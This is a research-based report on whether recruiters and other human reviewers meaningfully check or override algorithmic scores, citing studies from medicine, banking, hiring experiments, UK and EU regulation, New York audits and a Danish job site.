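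| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Honest | Exaggerated | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Computer, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person, hidden rules | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Computer, hidden rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Students who lied to the computer told bigger lies than those who lied to a person when the rules were hidden, but it made little difference who did the checking when the rules were known. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups. Protte and Mir Djawadi's comparison of the size of the lies includes only the students who lied, and the two groups with hidden rules had 22 and 17 of them, a small number to base a hiring policy on.

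The results still give employers some reason to tell recruiters how an automated check works. But people who know the rules can keep their lies small. Among students facing a computer, 39 percent exaggerated a little when they knew the rules, compared with 11 percent when they did not. A small lie may be enough for a recruiter, because an applicant 3.5 points below the cut-off does not need a perfect rating to pass.

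### Do recorded reasons match what happened?

Medicine offers a way to check whether people give true reasons for overriding a computer. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may be dangerous together. Doctors who override the warning often have to say why, and the patient's records may show whether the reason was true.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 of these warnings at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area. Doctors and other prescribers overrode about 60 percent of them. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides to be medically appropriate, then searched the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what they said.

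| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | Supported by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

The prescribers who gave no explanation seem to have had a reason more often than those who promised to monitor the patient actually did so. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers accepted any plausible reason they could find in the notes when the prescriber had given none, but counted a promise to monitor as kept only if the prescriber had ordered the right test in time. Still, it shows that an employer shouldn't assume that a neat reason is true or that a recruiter who gives none is hiding something.

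A busy prescriber may also sincerely promise to monitor and then forget. The records don't show whether someone forgot or just picked the first option on the list to dismiss the warning. The sample came from the prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so others may have kept more of their promises.

In hiring, a colleague can immediately check a claim about a missing job against the CV. But "I'll test his skills in the interview" is a promise, so someone has to check after the interview whether it was kept. An employer that accepts such reasons without checking them later may end up with records as unreliable as the ones in Boston.

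Some people give no useful reason when they override a system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers more than four million overrides of medication alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Staff selected no reason for 38 percent of them. For another 43 percent, they selected "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed their own reason fewer than 14,000 times, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Employers that only make recruiters fill in a box could get similarly uninformative answers.

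Records of agreement can be misleading too. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors could accept the recommendation, override it with a reason, or choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. They chose the reminder 15 percent of the time. Samal and colleagues say some doctors may have been too busy to act, while others may have used the reminder to avoid explaining themselves.

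Doctors who accepted the recommendation often didn't act on it. Accepting created an order that they still had to sign, and they signed only a third of the orders to start one common type of blood pressure drug. Counting acceptances would have overstated how much doctors agreed with the software. But many doctors also followed the advice without using the alert. Doctors who received the alerts took the recommended action in 50 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for those who didn't.

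Hiring software may have similar gaps. A recruiter who doubts a high score can accept the recommendation, put the applicant on the shortlist and never call, or leave the application "on hold" until the job is filled. Neither appears in the records as an override. These medical studies don't show whether co-authors would record better reasons, because they did not compare doctors who had helped design the alerts with doctors who hadn't.

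### Changing the inputs until the score passes

People in the hospitals could override the computer openly. Loan officers at one large European bank could not, and they changed the information they gave the computer instead. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans at the bank. A loan officer entered facts such as the customer's income and debts, and a formula turned them into a rating from 1 (the best) to 24. The system rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off, but officers could change the information and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

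Officers also had good reason to try, because they could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary based on how many loans they made and on what terms, regardless of whether customers repaid.

On 4 May 2009, one officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with €23,000 of debts and an income of €1,900 a month. The application was rated 12 and failed, because the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and reduced the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11, enough to pass. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

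Some changes corrected genuine mistakes, but honest corrections shouldn't cluster around the cut-off. When the cut-off was 11, officers requested an average of 1.93 ratings for applications that first scored 11 and just passed, and 2.76 for those that first scored 12 and just failed. Before January 2009, when the cut-off was 14, the jump came between 14 and 15.

Customers whose officers had tried several times were also more likely to default. Among loans that just passed at 11, 10.1 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8 percent of the others. There was no such difference further from the cut-off. Defaults were more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers could leave out a debt or cost without proof, but they needed a document to add income.

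A later version of the research, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor results did more of it towards the end of the year.

The bank's official records didn't show any of this, because they included only the last rating for each application. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a separate risk-management system that the bank rarely used and most loan officers didn't know about. A hiring tool that saves only the final version of an applicant's details would hide the same kind of behaviour.

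Recruiters don't usually earn a bonus for every applicant who passes a cut-off, although agency recruiters may earn commission when an employer hires their candidate. The loan officers also entered facts that somebody could in principle check, whereas recruiters may have to enter opinions, such as a rating of how well an applicant communicates.

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied loan officers who were both co-authors and reviewers of the same score, at six Swiss banks that lent to small businesses. A formula rated each business from its financial results and its loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The officer could then override the rating, but had to file a report explaining why. For 77 percent of the 10,568 ratings, a second employee, called a credit officer, had to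 approve the result and could change it.

These loan officers exaggerated their ratings more when a credit officer had to approve them. Brown and colleagues estimate that about one in five of these ratings was one notch higher, on an eight-notch scale, than it would otherwise have been. The loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

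For businesses with strong financial results, whose ratings depended most on the seven answers, loan officers exaggerated more through the answers than through overrides, which is especially relevant to hiring. The need for approval raised these ratings by 0.21 notches through the answers and by only 0.05 through overrides, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Credit officers reversed about one in six overrides, but there was no clear sign that they corrected inflated answers. Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers, perhaps because they had learned what credit officers would let through.

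The comparison is mainly between banks, which may have differed in other ways. In the one bank with plenty of ratings both with and without approval, the effect was smaller and uncertain once the researchers accounted for the officers' experience. This is still the closest test of where people hide a disagreement when they can both contribute to a score and override it, and it doesn't favour co-authoring. When someone checked their overrides, these officers mostly disguised their disagreement as an opinion about the client. But the loan officers who could only re-enter the facts show that taking away the right to override doesn't solve the problem.

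### How the 61.5 applicant passes without an override

In the earlier example, the applicant who scored 61.5 missed the cut-off of 65. If the recruiter changes the weights for experience, skills and the work sample from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 35, 30 and 35, the total becomes

0.35 × 55 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.35 × 80 = 19.25 + 18 + 28 = 65.25.

The applicant now passes, and the software logs no override because the recruiter's decision matches the adjusted score. But the recruiter disagreed with the original score just as much as someone who left the score at 61.5 and shortlisted the applicant anyway.

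New weights also affect everyone else. Suppose another applicant for the same job has plenty of experience but a weak work sample:

| | Experience | Skills | Work sample | Total with 50/30/20 | Total with 35/30/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 55 | 60 | 80 | 61.5, fails | 65.25, passes |
| Second applicant | 75 | 60 | 50 | 65.5, passes | 61.75, fails |

An ordinary override would have let the first applicant through without harming the second. The new weights reject the second applicant, and the recruiter may never have opened that application.

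The change could still be honest if, say, the recruiter has read 40 work samples and now thinks they reveal more about the job than years of experience do. That recruiter should be willing to apply the new weights to everyone, explain them without mentioning the first applicant and keep them for the next similar vacancy. A recruiter who tried four sets of weights in five minutes and stopped at the first one that produced 65 would find the new weights harder to explain. Only a log of every attempt would show which of these happened. Kaan Esendemir, a designer of business AI systems, says in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* that companies usually record the final outcome of an override but not always the disagreement itself.

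The most obvious safeguard is to fix the weights before anyone reads the applications. Recruiters then can't adjust the weights to help an applicant they like. But they could still favour someone they expected to apply, such as a colleague or a friend, by choosing weights of 35, 30 and 35 from the start. That would be harder if several people had to agree on the weights. Fixing the weights also prevents honest improvements, because recruiters may learn what matters in a job only after seeing who has applied.

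An employer could instead allow late changes but calculate every total under both the old and the new weights. The file would then show that the first applicant's score rose from 61.5 to 65.25 and that the second applicant went from a pass to a fail. The employer could treat both results as overrides and ask for a reason for each. This would reveal disguised overrides while still letting recruiters correct a bad formula.

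Fixing the weights still leaves the other inputs open to manipulation. If the recruiter's own rating counts towards the total, anyone who has seen the 61.5 can work out what rating would get the first applicant through. Recruiters should enter their rating before they see the total. When they correct a fact, the software should keep the original entry and prompt them to say what the correction is based on. Whoever reviews the file should check some of the ratings and corrections as well as the overrides, since the Swiss credit officers left most of the inflated answers unchanged.

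Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on recruiters, and they could backfire if they made honest disagreement more work than the alternatives. For example, a recruiter who has to write a report to override a score, but can change the weights with a slider, has an obvious reason to change the weights instead.

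## Do people who only review AI recommendations catch its mistakes?

Reviewers can only override a mistake if they notice it, however honest they are. Several experiments have tested whether they do. Most were about hiring, though not all used recruiters. The mistakes ranged from a shortlist that favoured one race to a mark that was plainly wrong to anyone who checked the answer key beside it, which helps explain why the results differ. None included co-authors, so the experiments can't show whether people who helped produce a recommendation would review it better.

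### Shortlists that favoured one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 online participants in the United States to shortlist candidates in four rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, using a job description and the candidates' résumés. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job. The researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose the fifth candidate, so every remaining shortlist had two people from one group and one from the other.

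Participants had no AI in the first round. In later rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI. Some were balanced, some were moderately biased at rates based on real language models, and some included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share that favoured White candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly White candidates |
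|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

The 90 percent figure means that each White candidate had about a 95 percent chance of being shortlisted, compared with 55 percent for each equally qualified candidate in the other group. It does not mean that 90 percent of the people shortlisted were White, since every shortlist included at least one person from each group. Without the AI, candidates in both groups had about a 75 percent chance.

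But participants had little chance of spotting a mistake. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant passing over a better one. Two White men on one shortlist are not evidence of bias, which shows up only across many shortlists. An employer could find it by comparing how often the tool recommends people from each group, but a recruiter filling one vacancy probably couldn't, even as a co-author.

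In an exploratory analysis, even participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor were influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. The analysis also found no sign that people with hiring experience chose differently.

The only thing that seemed to help was taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting task is meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. People who took it were up to 13 percentage points more likely to favour candidates who went against the stereotype for that kind of job, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test doesn't seem to have helped people notice the AI's bias. It shifted their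 choices away from the stereotype in general, so it could make things worse if the AI already favoured candidates who went against the stereotype.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

Professionals might review more carefully than online participants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The HR professionals acted as employers and the bankers as lenders.

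The "applicants" were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. The HR professionals made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned money for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals chose without help, and the others saw grades from an AI that predicted performance from the same facts. One version of the AI ignored gender and nationality. The other used both, and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and the screen showed how each fact affected the grade.

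The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI's advice as the fair AI's. They don't seem to have accepted whatever the AI recommended, since the Lab's earlier summary, *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The two summaries are compatible because people can follow two tools equally often without following either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

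The AI's weak influence still changed who the professionals favoured, so "largely ignored" is an overstatement. Without an AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Their own preferences mattered about as much with an AI as without one.

These professionals often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not filter out its discrimination. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to prevent this kind of harm.

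The professionals also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory recommendations. In the researchers' tests, the discriminatory hiring model predicted performance with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the fair one. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. So for someone paid for results, an unfair recommendation was not necessarily a mistake.

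In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, professionals saw their role as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company's interests first. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter can't override a score "when and only when it is wrong" if nobody has said whether an accurate but discriminatory score counts as wrong.

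### Recruiters with a better AI

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, professional recruiters decided which applicants for a software job were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua could check their decisions because the applications used data from real people who had taken an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. They were told how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on twelve applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

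Dell'Acqua expected a better AI to make recruiters less careful, and set out a mathematical model of why. In the model, checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a recruiter thinks checking is worth the effort only when the AI has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 25 percent of the time, the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. If a better AI is wrong only 15 percent of the time, the recruiter checks none and gets 15 percent of the decisions wrong. In the full version, the AI's chance of being wrong varies between applicants, so recruiters check only the applications where it is high.

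These were the results for the 32 applications after the practice round:

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, but about as much as those with no AI. This suggests that the worse AI slowed people down more than that the better one made them careless. The groups did not differ significantly in how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

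The extra ten seconds helped very little. Recruiters with the worse AI were right about one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, which could easily be chance. They also did better on a measure that took their confidence into account, but that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The model assumes that checking always works, but recruiters without an AI were right only 72 percent of the time, and skipping a check does little harm if it would have revealed little.

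In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it, but they were right only about 74 percent of the time. For every 100 applications, they must therefore have overridden about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI made about as many good overrides as bad ones. Recruiters whose AI was always right still got about 15 percent of their decisions wrong by overriding it.

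Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might have affected recruiters more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

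This evidence doesn't justify buying a worse tool. The experiment suggests that telling recruiters to look harder won't help much if the application lacks the information they need to spot an error. Recruiters in the experiment judged a single skill, from limited information, for a bonus, so usage data from a real job portal may be a better guide to everyday work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's grade

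Making reviewers commit to a view before they see the recommendation is another way to keep them independent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that deciding first reduced over-reliance on an AI, but that people liked it less.

Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, tested this kind of review at a non-profit in Ghana that was recruiting graduates to teach in rural schools. The non-profit's staff and former teaching fellows used detailed criteria to grade six short essays per applicant from 1 to 5, and applicants who scored at least 18 in total could attend an assessment day. The researchers randomly assigned each of 697 applications to one of three groups. People working alone graded the first group, and GPT-4 graded the second. In the third, people recorded a first grade for each essay, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final one.

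Evaluators' first grade matched GPT-4's only 36 percent of the time. When the two differed, evaluators changed their grade in 28.5 percent of cases, often moving only part of the way toward GPT-4's. Their final grade still differed in 80.6 percent of the initial disagreements, so seeing the AI's grade raised overall agreement from 36 to about 48 percent.

The assessors at the next stage had not graded the essays and did not know which method had selected each applicant.

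| | People alone | People who then saw the AI's grade | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the assessment day | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted an offer | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |
| Offers per 100 people invited | 35 | 38 | 42 |

Showing people the AI's grade did not significantly increase offers or hires, but using the AI alone did. Much of the AI's advantage came from letting nearly everyone through. The organisation leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, so inviting more people leads to more hires. An employer with one vacancy and expensive interviews would gain less.

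GPT-4 also seems to have ranked applicants better than people. Among roughly the 50 highest-graded applicants in each group, those chosen by GPT-4 were 17 percentage points more likely to receive an offer than those chosen by people alone. Applicants chosen by people who had seen GPT-4's grades fell in between, and did not differ significantly from either group. So there is good evidence that GPT-4 graded better than unaided people, but it's less clear how much the evaluators' overrides worsened the selection.

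Every evaluator formed a view before seeing the AI's grade, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first mattered. They might have been just as stubborn if they had seen the AI's grade first. A disagreement also doesn't prove that either side was wrong, since two people who graded the same essay independently agreed only 44 percent of the time.

Deciding first may also have made evaluators' first judgments less careful. They knew in advance which applications would come with an AI grade, and they spent about 10 percent less time on those before entering their first grade. In total, essays with AI help took 13 to 17 percent longer to grade. A recruiter who knows that a score is coming might enter a rough rating to reach the next screen. Employers that want an independent view could show the score for only some applications, without saying in advance which ones.

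Evaluators made some overrides for a reason that wasn't in the grading criteria. Detection software classified about 45 percent of the essays as AI-written. When evaluators initially disagreed with GPT-4 about one of these essays, they overrode it about 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for other essays, and the difference grew as they graded more applications. They probably thought a polished essay was weak evidence about an applicant who hadn't written it. That worry is reasonable, but GPT-4's advantage over people alone was, if anything, larger for applications that were entirely AI-written.

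A recruiter with the same worry might write "weak example of leadership" on a form that accepts only reasons tied to the official criteria, and the employer would never learn that the real objection was to the chatbot.

Asking recruiters to judge first also assumes that their judgment is worth protecting. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared professional recruiters with a commercial AI tool that many large companies use. Both scored the same recorded interviews, in which more than 1,000 applicants for technology jobs answered questions with no interviewer present. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work a year later and how senior their jobs were.

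The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the study doesn't directly test whether they would have caught its mistakes. It does show that they tended to score later answers much like the first one, and that their scores varied with the time of day. They would bring these weaknesses to reviewing the AI's scores. Entering their own ratings before seeing the AI's score would prevent it from influencing them, but wouldn't remove these weaknesses. The comparison may slightly favor the AI, because some applicants may later have found work at companies that use the same tool, in which case its scores would partly predict its own effect on hiring.

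### When the score is too low

The evaluators in Ghana changed their grades in about 62 percent of cases when GPT-4's grade was lower than theirs, but in only about 23 percent when it was higher. People may find harsh advice more convincing, but there could also be a sensible reason for the difference. GPT-4 gave a higher grade than the evaluator for 56 percent of essays and a lower one for only 8 percent, so a lower grade from such a generous marker was a stronger reason to recheck the essay.

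*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) avoided this problem by using mistakes of known size. In an online survey, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's five answers, a list of which ones were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the mark should have been 8, and others saw one, so it should have been 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked them to enter the mark they thought was right.

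| | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 3 points too low | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Mark 3 points too high | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too low, the remaining error was 22 percent larger if the mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too high. The script and the mark were the same under both labels, so the teachers must have been reacting to the label.

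But the AI label was only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague also left about half or more of the error in place, even with the correct answer in front of them. They may have stayed close to the first mark they saw, or they may have disliked giving a 2 and wanted to reward effort. The experiment can't tell which, because nobody marked the work without seeing a 5 first. Under both labels, teachers corrected low marks more fully than high ones, although the AI label made them less ready to raise a low mark.

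Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they saw harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague overall, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. But they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The effect was clear among younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology, but not among older or less confident ones. The differences between these groups were uncertain, but they give employers no reason to assume their most tech-savvy recruiters will be the best reviewers.

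The teachers were not recruiters, and they were marking one invented exercise with nothing at stake for a real student. But staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, who were making real decisions, may also have found it harder to resist a false warning than to notice when a warning was missing. If recruiters react the same way, they will be slowest to question the AI when it marks an applicant down unfairly, and those are also the mistakes an employer is least likely to discover later. A company could look for these mistakes by giving recruiters a random sample of low-scoring applications with the scores removed and asking which deserve an interview.

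## What do audits and usage records of hiring tools show?

The people in those experiments looked at every case the researchers gave them, but a recruiter at work may never open a low-scoring application. In Europe, this can affect which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect, unless they explicitly consent, a contract makes it necessary or another law authorises it. The European Commission proposed rewriting the article, but a draft compromise among member states seems to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The UK had the same rule but relaxed it on 5 February 2026. Employers there may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards and let people challenge the result, the law firm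 Kingsley Napley explains. The EU's AI Act will add two duties. Under Article 14, developers must build hiring tools so that people can oversee them and override their output. Under Article 26, employers must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The EU did not change either article when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it moved the start date for hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

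Article 111 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts systems already on the market or in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 and keeps it largely unchanged might never have to meet the new standard.

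### Low scores that nobody checks

Most of the UK employers that talked to the ICO thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. The regulator disagreed, and *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, describes frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

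One of the ICO's case studies describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore be treated differently, because a manager weighs up the successful applicant's answers while the software in effect rejects the other.

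The ICO's test is whether someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Some employers don't give anyone that chance. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can review the application. Recruiters in such a process may review only the applicants who meet the threshold.

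This also distorts what an employer learns from overrides. Suppose a tool recommends interviewing 200 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 800, and 5 percent of the recommendations in each group are wrong. A manager who reads only the 200 can find at most 10 of the 50 mistakes. All of this manager's overrides will be rejections of people the tool liked, so the company may conclude that its tool is sometimes too generous and never too harsh. If someone read 60 of the 800 other applications, chosen at random, the chance that they included at least one wrong rejection would be about

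1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The reader would still have to recognise the mistake.

The ICO also describes fit scores that depend on weights set by the recruiter for traits such as being adaptable or resourceful. Recruiters were therefore already helping to write scores in the kind of process where low-scoring applicants got little attention. This suggests that giving recruiters a say in the formula won't by itself get anyone to read the rejected applications. It doesn't show that co-authors are careless reviewers, because the person who set the weights may not have been the manager who read the dashboard, and the ICO did not compare employers that let recruiters set weights with those that didn't.

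Helping to configure a score also doesn't count as human involvement in the decisions that follow. The ICO reasons that people do this work long before the tool assesses anyone, so it can't change what happens to a particular applicant. If experts built a score and a UK employer then let it reject people, as might happen with Sapia.ai's "architects", the employer would be making solely automated decisions. This would be legal but would require the extra safeguards. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who co-authors the score by rating each applicant individually might count as involved, provided the rating carries enough weight to change the result.

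The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful review of every candidate and automated decisions with safeguards. The second option has an advantage, because an employer that admits its software rejects people must tell them so and let them contest the result, whereas one that relies on a manager's hurried clicks may do neither. ICO staff found that employers often lacked the required safeguards because they didn't realise they were making automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

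The ICO can't say how common this is, because its evidence came from employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. It stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Employers that volunteer to speak to a regulator may be more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, so that figure is only a rough guide.

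According to ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the regulator audited several providers and developers of hiring tools, rather than employers, in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. It noticed during the audits that employers could use fit scores to make decisions, even though many providers had not designed or marketed their tools for that. Its later conversations with employers suggest that they are doing this.

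### What New York's bias audits leave out

In New York City, whether an employer needs an audit can depend on how much humans are involved in the hiring decision. Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

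*New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, from another law firm, Fisher Phillips, points out that an employer can avoid the law by making sure human managers play the predominant role. The employer is the first to judge whether its managers play that role, so this may be a weaker incentive for real review than it seems. The ICO found that UK employers often got a similar judgment wrong.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, or gives them high scores, and then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get an *impact ratio*. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact" studies instead of bias audits because they test for only one kind of bias, against a few groups.

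None of these figures shows how often people overrode the tool, in which direction or why. Consider two companies that each have 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Tool recommends | Impact ratio of the tool | After managers' overrides | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 50 men, 50 women | 1.00 | 50 men, 35 women | 0.70 |
| Second company | 50 men, 35 women | 0.70 | 50 men, 50 women | 1.00 |

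The first company would rank higher in an audit of the tools' recommendations, even though its managers turned down 15 women the tool had recommended. The second company would have to publish a poor result, despite its managers adding 15 women to the list. Auditing the final choices instead would correct the ranking but hide the overrides, because neither company's final list shows what the tool recommended.

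In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer the complaint was about. The city had received few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

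The city had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data and methods. DLA Piper adds that the city had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office about possible violations.

Nobody has proved these potential violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that ignored the law or decided it didn't apply to them. It mainly shows that two official reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same documents, which is worrying because the public sees almost nothing else.

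The city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits, report that the city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, and did not promise to investigate all the ones the Comptroller had flagged. Its most useful promise for this report is to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. An inspector who watches a manager work through a list of applicants could see whether the low-scoring ones are ever opened, which impact ratios don't measure.

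### What Jobindex recruiters did with the AI's list

A much larger set of records comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job site, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters skipped the list in 21,695 of them, or 37 percent. Across all the jobs, they contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, or roughly 23 times per job.

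Kaya and Bogers wanted to know whether using the AI changed the balance between men and women. For each group of candidates, they calculated

parity ratio = (share of available women chosen) / (share of available men chosen).

If recruiters contacted 4 percent of the women in the database and 5 percent of the men, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 1 means men and women were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. For each job in the table, the AI's "top picks" are the first names on its list, up to the number of people the recruiter contacted.

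| Candidates | Female-to-male parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| AI's top picks, jobs where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| Contacted through recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.876 |

The recruiters' choices were more balanced than the AI's, and most balanced when they looked at its list before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination works better than either alone, and suggest that seeing the recommendations influenced how recruiters searched afterwards.

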